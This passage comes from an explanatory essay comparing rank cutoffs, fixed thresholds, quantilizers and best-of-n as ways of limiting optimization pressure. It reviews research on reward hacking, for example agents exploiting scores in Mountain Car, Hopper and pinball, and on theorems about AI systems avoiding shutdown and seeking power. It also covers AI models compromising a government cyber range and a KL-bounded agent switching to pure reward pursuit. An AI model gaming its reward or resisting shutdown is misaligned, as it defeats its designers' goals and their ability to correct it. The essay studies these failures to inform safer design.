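| 10,000 | 99.995% | 88.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 98.3 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

A fixed threshold and a rank cutoff both protect against the effects of a larger search budget if the agent stops at the first plan that passes. Best-of-n does so only if someone fixes n. This difference matters most when a wider search finds plans with wrong scores.

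A rank cutoff needs enough samples to locate the boundary. With 1,000 staff plans, the estimate of where the top 1% begins is typically off by about 1.2 points. The agent might then accept 0.7% or 1.3% of plans instead of 1%, which puts the multiplier between about 76 and 145. With 10,000 plans, the typical error shrinks to about 0.4 points. More samples make the estimate more precise but don't raise the boundary.

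### Ordinal optimization

Engineers have used ranks to define "good enough" in very large sets of options since 1992, when Yu-Chi Ho, a control theorist at Harvard, and two colleagues introduced ordinal optimization. It was meant for problems such as designing a factory or a communications network, where there may be billions of possible designs and the only way to evaluate one is to run a slow, noisy simulation. Ho proposed looking for a design in the top few percent instead of the best one.

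One of the method's two main ideas is that order is easier to estimate than value, just as it is easier to tell which of two boxes is heavier than how much each weighs. Suppose two designs differ by 1 point in true value and each simulation has noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. After 100 simulations of each design, the typical error in a design's estimated value is 0.5 points, and the chance of ranking the two in the wrong order is about 8%. Running 400 simulations of each only halves the error in value, but it cuts the chance of a wrong order to about 0.2%.

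The other idea is to soften the goal. The engineer defines a good-enough set, such as the top 50 of 1,000 designs, and uses a fast, crude model to select some designs for careful study. The engineer wants a high probability that at least one of the selected designs is in the good-enough set. Choosing 50 designs at random gives about a 93% chance of including at least one of the top 50, and a crude model that is at all informative does better.

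With a rank cutoff, the number of random samples needed doesn't depend on how many designs exist. To have a 95% chance of finding a design in the top 1%, an engineer needs 299 samples, whether there are a million designs or far more than anyone could list. The number needed to meet a fixed value threshold can't be calculated in advance, because nobody knows what fraction of the designs will meet it.

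But a high rank in a very large space may mean little. The top 1% of 10 billion designs contains 100 million, and the best of them may be far better than the rest. If only one design in a billion works, almost everything in the top 1% fails. An engineer could also make the top 1% easier to reach by adding useless designs to the space. Ordinal optimization therefore works best when someone has already limited the space to sensible designs, much as a quantilizer depends on a sensible reference distribution.

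Ho also had a different purpose, which was to save computation when simulations contain random noise. Running more simulations wouldn't correct a score that leaves out something important, such as the danger of relying on one warehouse, because the error would be the same every time.

### Options that keep other options open

Some actions matter mainly because of the options they leave available later. In 2021, Alexander Turner and co-authors proved that, in a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions, most reward functions favour actions that keep more future outcomes reachable. An agent that shuts down can reach no other outcomes, so most reward functions in the model favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli showed that many agents that don't maximize also tend to keep more outcomes reachable.

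Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The agent can run into a ghost and die, or survive and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer chooses death in the two cases where death is worth 10 and survives in the other four.

A threshold agent with t = 3 that gives each passing outcome an equal chance always survives in the two cases where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one kind of fruit both pass, so it survives half the time. Averaged across all six cases, it survives two-thirds of the time, as often as the maximizer.

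The two averages match because both agents choose based only on utilities. Across all possible shuffles of the utilities, such an agent can't favour any outcome over another, so it reaches each of the three a third of the time. Two of the three require survival, so it survives two thirds of the time on average. Optimizing less hard changes how the agent behaves in particular cases but not this average.

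The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes, A, with a larger set, B, that contains n copies of A. For any utility function, at least n times as many of its shuffled versions lead the agent to B as to A. The proof starts with a utility function that leads the agent to A. Swapping the utilities of A's outcomes with those of each copy in turn produces n different functions that lead the agent to B.

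Having more options than A doesn't by itself ensure that B contains the best option in most cases. Suppose A offers one outcome for certain, while B offers two gambles between two other outcomes, one with odds of 70 to 30 and the other with odds of 30 to 70. The three outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 0, which can be assigned in six ways. In four of them, the 0 is in B, so B's better gamble is worth at most 7 and A's certain outcome is better, even though B has twice as many options. B contains no copy of A because neither gamble gives any outcome for certain.

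### Which rules the theorems cover

Turner and Tadepalli's list includes agents that maximize utility, minimize it, or choose options with a probability that rises smoothly with utility. It also includes satisficers that give each option meeting their threshold an equal chance, agents that draw k options and keep the best, and quantilizers. The theorem covers any rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options, so in this setting it applies equally to a threshold and a rank cutoff.

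The results for quantilizers and best-of-k assume that the agent draws uniformly from the options. This amounts to ranking within the option set, so ordinary behaviour gets no extra weight.

Suppose an AI can stop or carry on to one of two other outcomes, and that people in its position stop 90% of the time and choose each of the others 5% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can at most double the probability of each outcome, so it carries on at most 20% of the time. It favours stopping under all six assignments of utilities, so the theorem's conclusion fails.

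A threshold agent can draw from the same distribution. With t = 3 and the same utilities of 10, 5 and 0, it stops about 95% of the time in the four cases where stopping meets the threshold. But in the two cases where stopping is worth 0, it always carries on, which is ten times as often as people do. The reference distribution helps both agents, though only the rank cutoff limits how far the agent can depart from it.

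This protection could disappear in practice. People may find it unhelpful when an AI stops, and run it again until it does something. That removes stopping from the reference distribution, so safety then depends on the remaining behaviour.

The theorem also depends on which outcomes an agent can reach. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring a temple full of traps. An early learning algorithm, DQN, never got out of the first room, so changing the rewards beyond it could not change its behaviour. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explored far more of the game. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be easier to redirect towards distant outcomes, and that the tendency to keep options open will therefore grow with capability.

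### What the theorems leave open

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that these results are too weak to show that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. He focuses on the 2021 theorem but thinks many of his objections apply to its successors.

In one objection based on the problem of counting options, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

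Thorstad sees two possible responses. We could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers have an easy way to make them harmless. Or we could say that a sophisticated agent would regard all those states as much the same, and value them accordingly. The second response seems more plausible, but it undermines the original argument, because we could then predict little about what an agent will do from the number of states. Shutdown might count as one state or as thousands, depending on how someone builds the model.

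Thorstad's other main objection is to the shuffling of utilities. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. A shuffled version of his values would favour robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more versions that favour crime. None of this makes it likely that he would have ended up with such values. The theorem counts possible goals but doesn't measure how probable each one is, and training doesn't choose goals by shuffling them. In the hospital example, many shuffled scores would reward empty shelves, but nobody would deliberately choose one of them.

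How much this reassures us depends on how reliably training produces the intended goals, which the theorems don't address. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

Avoiding shutdown is also not the same as taking control. Thorstad points out that "power" in the 2021 theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales would also seek power in this sense. The claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower people needs a further argument, and he finds that Turner and his co-authors offer little more than a conjecture.

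*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more favorable assessment. It criticizes the existing theorems for making fairly specific assumptions about an agent's goals, especially that the agent maximizes, or has learned to maximize, a discounted sum of rewards over time. But it sees an important truth in the idea that power is useful for many different goals. It argues that such results are more likely to predict how AI systems behave if those systems will have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. A purchasing agent that can only submit orders has few such opportunities, whichever acceptance rule it uses.

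## What happens when the value estimate is wrong

Adding a plan to the option set doesn't change the other plans' scores, but errors in the value estimate can change them even when the set stays the same. How much these errors matter under each rule depends on whether they preserve the order of the plans, shuffle it at random, or are concentrated among the highest scores.

### Errors that keep the order

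Suppose a mistake in the price data adds 5 points to every plan's score. The plans stay in the same order, so the top 1% of staff plans doesn't change. But a fixed threshold of 73.3 now accepts about 3.4% of staff plans, including some that would have scored as little as 68.3 without the mistake. If the mistake subtracts 5 points instead, the threshold accepts only about 0.24%.

| Error in the scores | Staff plans that reach 73.3 | Lowest correct score that passes | Risk multiplier of the threshold agent |
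|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 73.3 | 100 |
| Every plan gains 5 points | 3.4% | 68.3 | 30 |
| Every plan loses 5 points | 0.24% | 78.3 | 420 |
| Distances from 50 double | 12% | 61.6 | 8 |
| Distances from 50 halve | 1 in 600,000 | 96.5 | 600,000 |

A 1% rank cutoff gives the top row's results at every scale. In the bottom row, the threshold agent searches for a one-in-600,000 plan with the same t. A fixed threshold holds only the estimated value constant, so a change in scale changes both the true value a plan must have and the selection pressure.

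The rank cutoff keeps this advantage only if someone rescores the reference plans whenever the scoring changes. If the agent worked out last year that the top 1% begins at 73.3 and has kept that number since, it is using a fixed threshold.

Learned scores have this problem even when nobody makes a mistake. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) took ten random prompts from a dataset of assistant conversations, had a language model write 100 responses to each, and compared each response's score with its rank among the 100. The relationship between score and rank varied a lot between prompts, so a single threshold could accept most of the responses to one prompt and almost none to another.

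### Training on ranks

Differences in scale also affect training. Developers commonly train a language model to maximize its average score minus a penalty for departing from a reference model. The ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to P(a) × exp(U(a)/β), where P(a) is the response's probability under the reference model, U(a) is its score, and β is the strength of the penalty. Training therefore moves the model much further from the reference model on a prompt where scores range over 10 points than on one where they range over 1 point, even if the responses to both vary equally in quality.

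Balashankar and colleagues replace each response's score with its rank, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that it beats. This puts every prompt on the same scale. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses almost the same quantity in a method called QRPO. A response that scores at least as high as 99% of reference responses gets a reward of 0.99.

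With finely graded scores, the ranks of reference responses always spread evenly between 0 and 1. This lets Matrenok and colleagues calculate exactly the constant that makes the ideal model's probabilities add up to 1:

Z = β × (exp(1/β) − 1)

Using raw scores requires estimating that constant by sampling. A few very high scores can dominate the estimate, and Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10^40 samples for normally distributed scores and β = 0.1.

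The formula also shows how strongly the method favors high-ranked responses. The best response has a rank of 1, so its probability rises by a factor of exp(1/β)/Z, which is almost exactly 1/β for small β. With β = 0.1, no response becomes more than about ten times as likely as before, so β limits selection much as q does. Matrenok and colleagues compare the ideal QRPO model to best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1. Real training only approximates the ideal model, so it doesn't guarantee the 1/β limit.

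On a set of LeetCode programming problems, a model trained with QRPO passed 32.7% of test cases on average, up from 20.9% before this training. The best competing method reached 30.2%. In the chat tests, QRPO clearly led in some settings and roughly tied with other methods in the rest. It showed little of the usual bias towards long answers, but so did REBEL, which uses differences between raw scores. Matrenok and colleagues credit the low bias to the good reward model that both methods used directly, so it isn't evidence for ranks in particular.

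Balashankar and colleagues report that rank-based training matched or beat the other methods they tried, and that it helps reduce reward hacking, where a model gets high scores without doing the task well. Replacing scores with ranks could plausibly help when one prompt's inflated scores would otherwise dominate training, but it can't correct a bad response's high rank because it leaves the order of the responses unchanged.

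Estimating ranks also takes samples. A standard inequality that Balashankar and colleagues use implies, with 95% confidence, that 100 reference responses put every estimated rank within about 14 percentage points of the true one. That is too imprecise to guarantee a 1% cutoff. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. With just one, the estimated rank is either 0 or 1, depending only on whether a response matched or beat that reference response. This worked well when the training examples came from a stronger model and nearly all of them belonged near the top.

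Ranks also ignore how much scores differ. If every staff plan scores between 76 and 78, a threshold of 73.3 accepts them all, so the risk multiplier is 1. A 1% rank cutoff still makes the plans it accepts 100 times as likely, for a gain of about a point that may be only noise.

### Errors that change the order

Random errors make both rules worse. In the earlier example, the standard deviations were 8 points for true value and 6 for random error, which gave scores a standard deviation of 10. Plans that scored at least 73.3, which were also the top 1%, had an average true value of 67.1.

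If the random error doubles to 12 points, the scores spread out and about 5% of staff plans reach the 73.3 threshold, many of them by luck. The plans that pass have an average true value of 59.0. The top 1% also contains more lucky plans, and its average true value falls to 61.8. The rank cutoff does a little better because it still accepts only 1% of plans, whereas the threshold becomes easier to pass.

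With errors like these, a stricter rule still gives better plans on average. This stops being true when errors collect among the highest scores.

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 equally likely staff plans. Twenty of them are harmful, and those twenty have the highest scores.

| Rule | Plans accepted | Chance of a harmful plan | Risk multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the staff | 10,000 | 0.2% | 1 |
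| Top 10% | 1,000 | 2% | 10 |
| Top 1% | 100 | 20% | 100 |
| A threshold that 30 plans reach | 30 | 67% | 333 |

The threshold does worst here because it is the strictest rule in the table. A threshold that 1,000 plans reached would give a 2% chance of harm, the same as the 10% rank cutoff. The designers can calculate the limit on this chance in advance for a rank cutoff, as 0.2%/q, but for a threshold they first need to know the acceptance rate.

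When some harmful plans are scored too high, a second error that lowers every score can raise the chance of harm. If the hospital uses a threshold of 73.3 and every score then falls by 5 points, only about 24 of the 10,000 plans still pass. Twenty of those are harmful, so the chance of harm rises from 20% to 83%. If every score instead rises by 5 points, about 340 plans pass and the chance of harm falls to 6%, but the agent also accepts more mediocre plans.

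Whether the 10% or the 1% cutoff is better for the hospital depends on how bad the harmful plans are. Based on the earlier averages, moving from the 10% cutoff to the 1% cutoff raises the score by about 9 points and the chance of harm by 18 percentage points. The 10% cutoff is better if a harmful plan's true value is more than about 51 points below its score.

### What a guarantee has to assume

If errors in the value estimate could take any form, no rule for choosing actions would be reliable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot might suspect the shower reading and bake cakes instead, but the reward for baking could be the faulty one.

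Everitt and colleagues prove that, without some assumption about the errors, no agent's worst case can be less than half as bad as that of the worst possible agent. Their proof pairs each possible world with one where the values are reversed, so a state worth 0.9 in one world is worth 0.1 in the other. The errors also differ, so that both worlds produce the same readings. The agent therefore behaves identically in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

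Carey assumes that the hidden part of true value averages at least −k over human demonstrations. In other words, if the designers forget to mention something, the people demonstrating the task mostly get it right anyway. The best strategy then depends on how large hidden gains and losses can be:

| Hidden gains | Hidden losses | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Unlimited | A quantilizer |
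| Unlimited | Limited | Maximizing the score or copying people, whichever guarantees more |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Copying people |

If no action has a hidden gain of more than c, a quantilizer's average true value is at least:

average score of accepted actions − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

Suppose the hospital uses a 10% cutoff, accepted plans score 67.5 on average, and k is 0.5 points. If there are no hidden gains, the guarantee is 62.5. If a plan can have a hidden gain of up to 2 points, the guarantee drops to 44.5, below the 49.5 the hospital could guarantee by copying its staff. The drop is large because small gains on most plans could offset serious losses on a few. The staff's average would still look fine, but the quantilizer might discard the plans with gains and keep the ones with losses.

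Maximizing can be the safer choice when losses are limited but gains are not. If the best available plan scores 98 and no plan has a hidden loss of more than 30 points, the maximizer is guaranteed at least 68. If a plan could have a hidden loss of 60 points, the guarantee falls to 38 and copying the staff is better. Carey proves that no other strategy can guarantee more than the better of these two.

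If hidden losses and gains can both be arbitrarily large, any departure from ordinary behaviour is a risk. An agent that doesn't copy people exactly must take some action more often than they do and another less often. Carey assigns a huge hidden loss to the first action and a gain to the second, balanced so that people's average outcome stays the same. The agent's average outcome then falls without limit as the loss grows. This applies to a quantilizer with any cutoff below 100% and to a threshold agent that rejects at least one action people take.

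The assumption of limited hidden gains seems reasonable for hospital purchasing, since no plan can save more money than the hospital spends. It is much harder to defend for an AI that advises a government or runs a research programme, because some of the ordinary decisions the AI discarded might have had enormous benefits that nobody had scored.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a score that an agent could exploit.

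| Environment | Score given to the agent | What the designer wanted | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper-RR | How far the robot leans forward | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball-RR | In-game score | Score well without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

The maximizing agents exploited the score in all three environments. In Mountain Car, the agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. The Hopper agent leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball where it could bounce indefinitely.

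The quantilizers were trained on the top-scoring demonstrations, with several cutoffs down to 1%. They achieved more true reward than the maximizers in every environment. They did substantially better than imitation of all the demonstrations only in Hopper, at the 1% cutoff (q = 0.01), and did somewhat worse than it in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

This pattern doesn't match the theory well. Carey's guarantee for quantilizers applies only to Video Pinball, because trapping the ball can only reduce true reward there. But stricter cutoffs didn't clearly raise even the in-game score in Video Pinball, so the trained agents may have failed to reproduce the good play they were meant to copy. If so, the test provides little evidence about the guarantee. Carey notes that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, whereas these agents learned from a limited sample and imitated it imperfectly.

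The experiments are also old and small. They show that avoiding maximization can help when the score has an obvious loophole, but they are weak evidence that quantilizing is better than copying people.

### A "quantilising" agent with a fixed threshold

Everitt and colleagues also studied an agent they called quantilising, after Taylor's work, but its acceptance rule is a fixed threshold. The agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks uniformly at random from the states with an observed reward of at least δ, goes to the chosen state and stays there.

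Rewards range from 0 to 1. Suppose that N states exist, that at most m of them have a false reward, and that A states pass the threshold. In the worst case, all m false states pass and are truly worth 0. The agent picks one of them with a probability of at most m/A, and otherwise gets at least δ. Its average true reward is therefore at least:

δ × (1 − m/A)

A higher threshold raises δ but usually shrinks A, which makes a false state more likely. To say how quickly A shrinks, Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common. For example, at least half the states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth must have 0.9 or more. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and remain there. The best threshold is then 1 − √(m/N), and the agent's shortfall, or regret, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards is at most:

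1 − (1 − √(m/N))²

With 20 false states among 10,000, the best threshold is about 0.955. At least 447 states pass it, so the chance of picking a false one is at most 4.5%, and the regret is at most 0.087 per step.

This is a good result for a fixed threshold, but it depends heavily on the assumption about common rewards. That assumption guarantees that at least a certain fraction of states pass at each threshold, which limits selection pressure in the way a rank cutoff does directly. Without the assumption, a threshold of 0.955 might accept only the 20 false states.

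Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximizes reward, spent almost all its time on the tile with a true reward of 0.

| Agent | True reward, 1 goal tile | True reward, 2 goal tiles | True reward, 4 goal tiles |
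|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Threshold of 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The results varied widely between runs, because an agent that settles on the false tile gets almost nothing. All three thresholds accept exactly the goal tiles and the false tile, so an agent should average about 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. Most of the averages fit these predictions, but with one goal tile the higher thresholds did far worse than 0.45. The definition of an acceptable action doesn't explain this, so the cause is probably in how the agent learned or explored. The formula recommends a threshold of 0.8 for this grid, but it assumes that high rewards are common, and with one goal tile they aren't.

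Random choice alone doesn't provide this protection. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same false state. An agent that randomizes over actions will nearly always end up in the false state, even if it favors high rewards, while one that randomizes over the two states picks the good one half the time. Randomizing over whole policies has a similar problem if most high-scoring policies get their reward from the same faulty source.

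### Where more selection stops helping

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) examine how these errors affect true reward as a best-of-n system draws more candidates. They compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

As n increases, true reward can rise to a peak and then fall, as it did in Schweisthal and colleagues' mathematics tests. It can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall at first and then recover. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that these are the only four possibilities for best-of-n whenever the true reward has upper and lower limits.

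The theorem seems too broad as stated. Suppose true reward is 1 for responses that score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is then 0.40 for a single draw, 0.61 for best-of-3, 0.05 for best-of-50 and almost 1 for best-of-10,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. A single peak does follow if the true reward of individual responses rises and then falls only once as their score percentile increases, which may be a reasonable assumption in many cases.

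To find the peak, Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of responses with both a score and a true reward, which might come from a more expensive model acting as a judge. HedgeTune works in three steps:

1. Convert each score to a percentile u between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate the average true reward, r(u), at each percentile.
3. Find the n at which drawing slightly more candidates would no longer change the average true reward.

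For best-of-n, the third step means solving this equation:

∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

Raising n makes a response at percentile u more likely when the factor 1 + n ln u is positive. At n = 100, this is true of responses above about the 99th percentile. Drawing more than 100 candidates therefore moves probability from the lower 99% of responses to the top 1%, which is worthwhile only if the top responses are truly better. A random sample of 1,000 responses would include only about ten from that top 1%, so there may be very little evidence about whether they are better.

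Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 responses to one prompt from a small model, Pythia-1.4B. They made the true reward equal to the score except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. As expected, the true reward from best-of-n eventually fell as n grew, and HedgeTune found the peak.

They also tested soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. When only the top 5% of responses had misleading scores, a well-tuned version achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more candidates. Because the researchers added the errors to the scores deliberately, the test shows that tuning can work, but not how common such errors are.

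Their other experiment is more realistic. They treated AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the true reward. They then trained much smaller reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong. Each small model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

Some of the small models produced the familiar peak, and choosing n well avoided the decline. Other models' scores conflicted with AlpacaRM's so consistently that the best policy was to ignore them and use the original model. This is reasonable evidence that the peak can arise from ordinary training, although the models were small and the "true" reward was itself a learned score.

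HedgeTune uses percentiles, so its recommended n stays correct if the scores later shift or stretch but keep the same order, whereas a threshold calibrated on the same data would need recalibrating. Neither n nor the threshold remains reliable if the errors spread to different responses.

### Rare, enormous errors

Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that training with a penalty on KL divergence from the reference model can still lead to reward hacking if the errors in the value estimate are heavy-tailed.

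Suppose a software bug gives a one-in-a-million response a score of 10,000, while ordinary responses score about 50. A model could give that response 1% of the time and behave normally otherwise. This would raise the average score by about 100 points with a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100. True value would hardly improve, and the misscored response would be 10,000 times as likely as before.

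The same strategy achieves little when scores don't have heavy tails. If scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a one-in-a-million response scores about 97.5. Choosing such a response 1% of the time raises the average score by less than half a point.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would give the faulty response a probability of at most one in 10,000, whatever its score. Training on ranks offers similar protection, because a score of 10,000 counts no more than any other top score. A fixed threshold also ignores how far a plan exceeds it, but it doesn't limit how much more likely a passing plan can become.

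The two rules still respond differently when such errors appear. Suppose a new bug gives 0.1% of staff plans enormous scores, though these plans are really worth 50 on average. The other scores are accurate. The table compares thresholds with rank cutoffs that accepted the same plans before the bug.

| Share accepted before the bug | Threshold | True value after the bug, threshold | True value after the bug, rank cutoff |
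|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.8 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| 1% | 73.3 | 74.2 | 74.3 |
| 0.1% | 80.9 | 66.8 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 87.2 | 53.6 | 50 |

Making either rule stricter helps up to a point and then makes things worse, as in best-of-n. But the strictest thresholds do better than the matching rank cutoffs, because faulty plans push good plans out under a rank cutoff but not under a threshold. With a rank cutoff of 0.1%, no good plans are left. If the bug affected 1% of plans, half the plans above 73.3 would still be good, but none of the top 1% would be.

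Rank cutoffs have a real weakness when faulty plans are common in the reference distribution. Their limit on the risk multiplier still holds, but it gives little protection.

### What sets q and what sets t

Designers can set q from an estimate of the average hidden harm, as in the earlier example of a hospital that can tolerate $20,000. If they can measure true reward on a sample, they can instead look for the point where it peaks, as Khalaf and colleagues do.

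To choose the threshold t, designers have to connect scores to true value, as the SITAlign researchers did by asking GPT-4 which responses were harmless. Knowing the size of the likely errors can help. In the boat-racing game Coastrunners, circling for boosts scored only about 20% more than winning the race. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent willing to give up about 20% of its observed reward could choose from many winning strategies. But the designers would need to know about the loophole, or guess its size, before setting the threshold.

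Each rule leaves one quantity unfixed, and designers can treat a sudden change in it as a warning. If the share of staff plans that reach the fixed threshold of 73.3 jumps from 1% to 3.4%, either the plans have improved or the scores have become inflated. Under a rank cutoff, the same change would raise the score at which the top 1% begins. Designers can't tell from the scores alone which has happened, so someone has to examine some of the plans.

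Designers should check the plans their rule accepts, even though those plans have the best scores. In the example with 20 harmful plans among 10,000, a buyer who reviewed 50 random staff plans would have less than a 10% chance of seeing a harmful one. If the buyer instead reviewed 50 plans from the top 1%, about ten would be harmful.

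## What happens when the reference distribution changes with capability

So far, the same staff have written the hospital's reference plans. But because 40 quarterly plans are too few to rank, the hospital might train a model to imitate its staff and compare the agent's plans with that model's output. A year later it might swap in a stronger model. It might also retrain the model on plans the agent selected, so that plans in last year's top 10% become ordinary. Each of these changes alters the effect of t and q, even though their values stay the same.

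### Better plans and harder tasks

In the simplest case, every reference score moves up or down by the same amount. Scores rise when the planner improves and fall when the task gets harder, for instance because suppliers start rationing syringes. The standard deviation stays at 10 throughout the table.

| Mean reference score | Share reaching 73.3 | Threshold agent's multiplier | Average accepted score, threshold | Top 1% begins at | Average accepted score, top 1% |
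|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.04% | 2,300 | 75.9 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| 50 | 1% | 100 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| 60 | 9% | 11 | 77.9 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| 70 | 37% | 2.7 | 80.2 | 93.3 | 96.7 |

The threshold agent's accepted plans score about the same in every row, but its multiplier ranges from under 3 to 2,300. The 1% cutoff fixes the multiplier at 100, but the scores of the plans it accepts vary by 30 points.

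A fixed threshold therefore accepts a larger share of reference plans when ability outgrows the task, and a much smaller share when the task outgrows ability. A gain of 10 points divides the multiplier by about 9, but a loss of 10 points multiplies it by about 23. If one reference plan in 10,000 has a hidden flaw, the threshold agent's worst-case chance of choosing a flawed plan rises from 1% to 23% during the syringe shortage. The rank cutoff keeps that chance at 1%, but its plans now average 66.7, which may leave some wards short.

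The fixed threshold looks better than the rank cutoff when the planner improves. If the mean score rises to 70, the rank cutoff still makes the plans it accepts 100 times as likely as they were without it, and it requires scores above 93, although a score of 73.3 already gave the wards enough.

How selective a fixed threshold is depends on the spread of the plans as well as their average. Suppose a new model raises the mean to 60 but writes more uniform plans, with a standard deviation of 5. Only 0.4% of its plans reach 73.3, so the threshold agent is more selective than it was with the staff, even though the typical plan is better. The top 1% begins at 71.6, slightly lower than before.

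When a test has a fixed pass mark, the acceptance rate can change suddenly from one model to a newer one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to test hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not take control of the protected part of the network in any run. The newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. An agent that sampled GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts until one passed might never have stopped, whereas with either newer model it would probably accept the first attempt.

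At that point the pass mark can't distinguish between the two newer models, although GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. A ranking by speed still could. The pass mark also doesn't reflect how a model succeeded, and a misconfigured router had given the models an easier way in than AISI intended. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders, so the result is better evidence of how the models perform on the test than of how they would perform against real companies.

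### A learned imitation of people

Suppose the hospital's staff would never cancel all the standing orders at once. Their plans alone can't rule this out, so a model trained on them might give the cancellation a probability of one in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses this model as its reference could then cancel everything once in 100 quarters. This is within its guarantee that no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it is under the model, but the guarantee doesn't hold relative to the staff, who would never choose this plan.

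In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine this gap for language models, which developers often train with a penalty on KL divergence from a base model that learned to predict human text. A base model that predicts well seldom gives a low probability to things people do, but it may still give a non-negligible probability to things people never do, and safety requires that probability to be negligible. Cohen and colleagues prove that even if a policy is arbitrarily close to the imitator, and the imitator is a very good fit to the trusted person, the policy's divergence from that person can be infinite.

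Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter hypotheses more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis that has predicted people well so far.
2. Write a variant that makes identical predictions until some specified event happens for the first time, and from then on predicts near-perfect pursuit of the agent's reward.
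3. The variant needs extra code to describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions. If this takes Δ more bits, the variant starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
4. Past data can't separate the two, because they have predicted the same things. The variant keeps its share of the weight until the event occurs.

When the event occurs, the imitator assigns near-perfect pursuit of reward a probability of at least about 2^−Δ. An agent can then switch completely to this behavior with no more than about Δ bits of divergence from the imitator, however safely the imitated people behaved.

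More data rules out only variants whose trigger has already happened. Simple unprecedented events keep occurring, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The threat to a quantilizer depends on q. If Δ is 20 bits and the imitator gives the dangerous policy exactly the minimum probability, the policy's reference probability is about one in a million. A quantilizer that ranks whole policies with q = 0.01 would choose it at most about one time in 10,000. An agent with a divergence budget of 20 bits, or about 14 nats, could choose it every time. A loose cutoff therefore gives some protection, provided the agent doesn't apply it separately at every step. But the theorem gives only a minimum, and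 nobody knows how much probability a real imitator gives to such policies.

#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token transcript.

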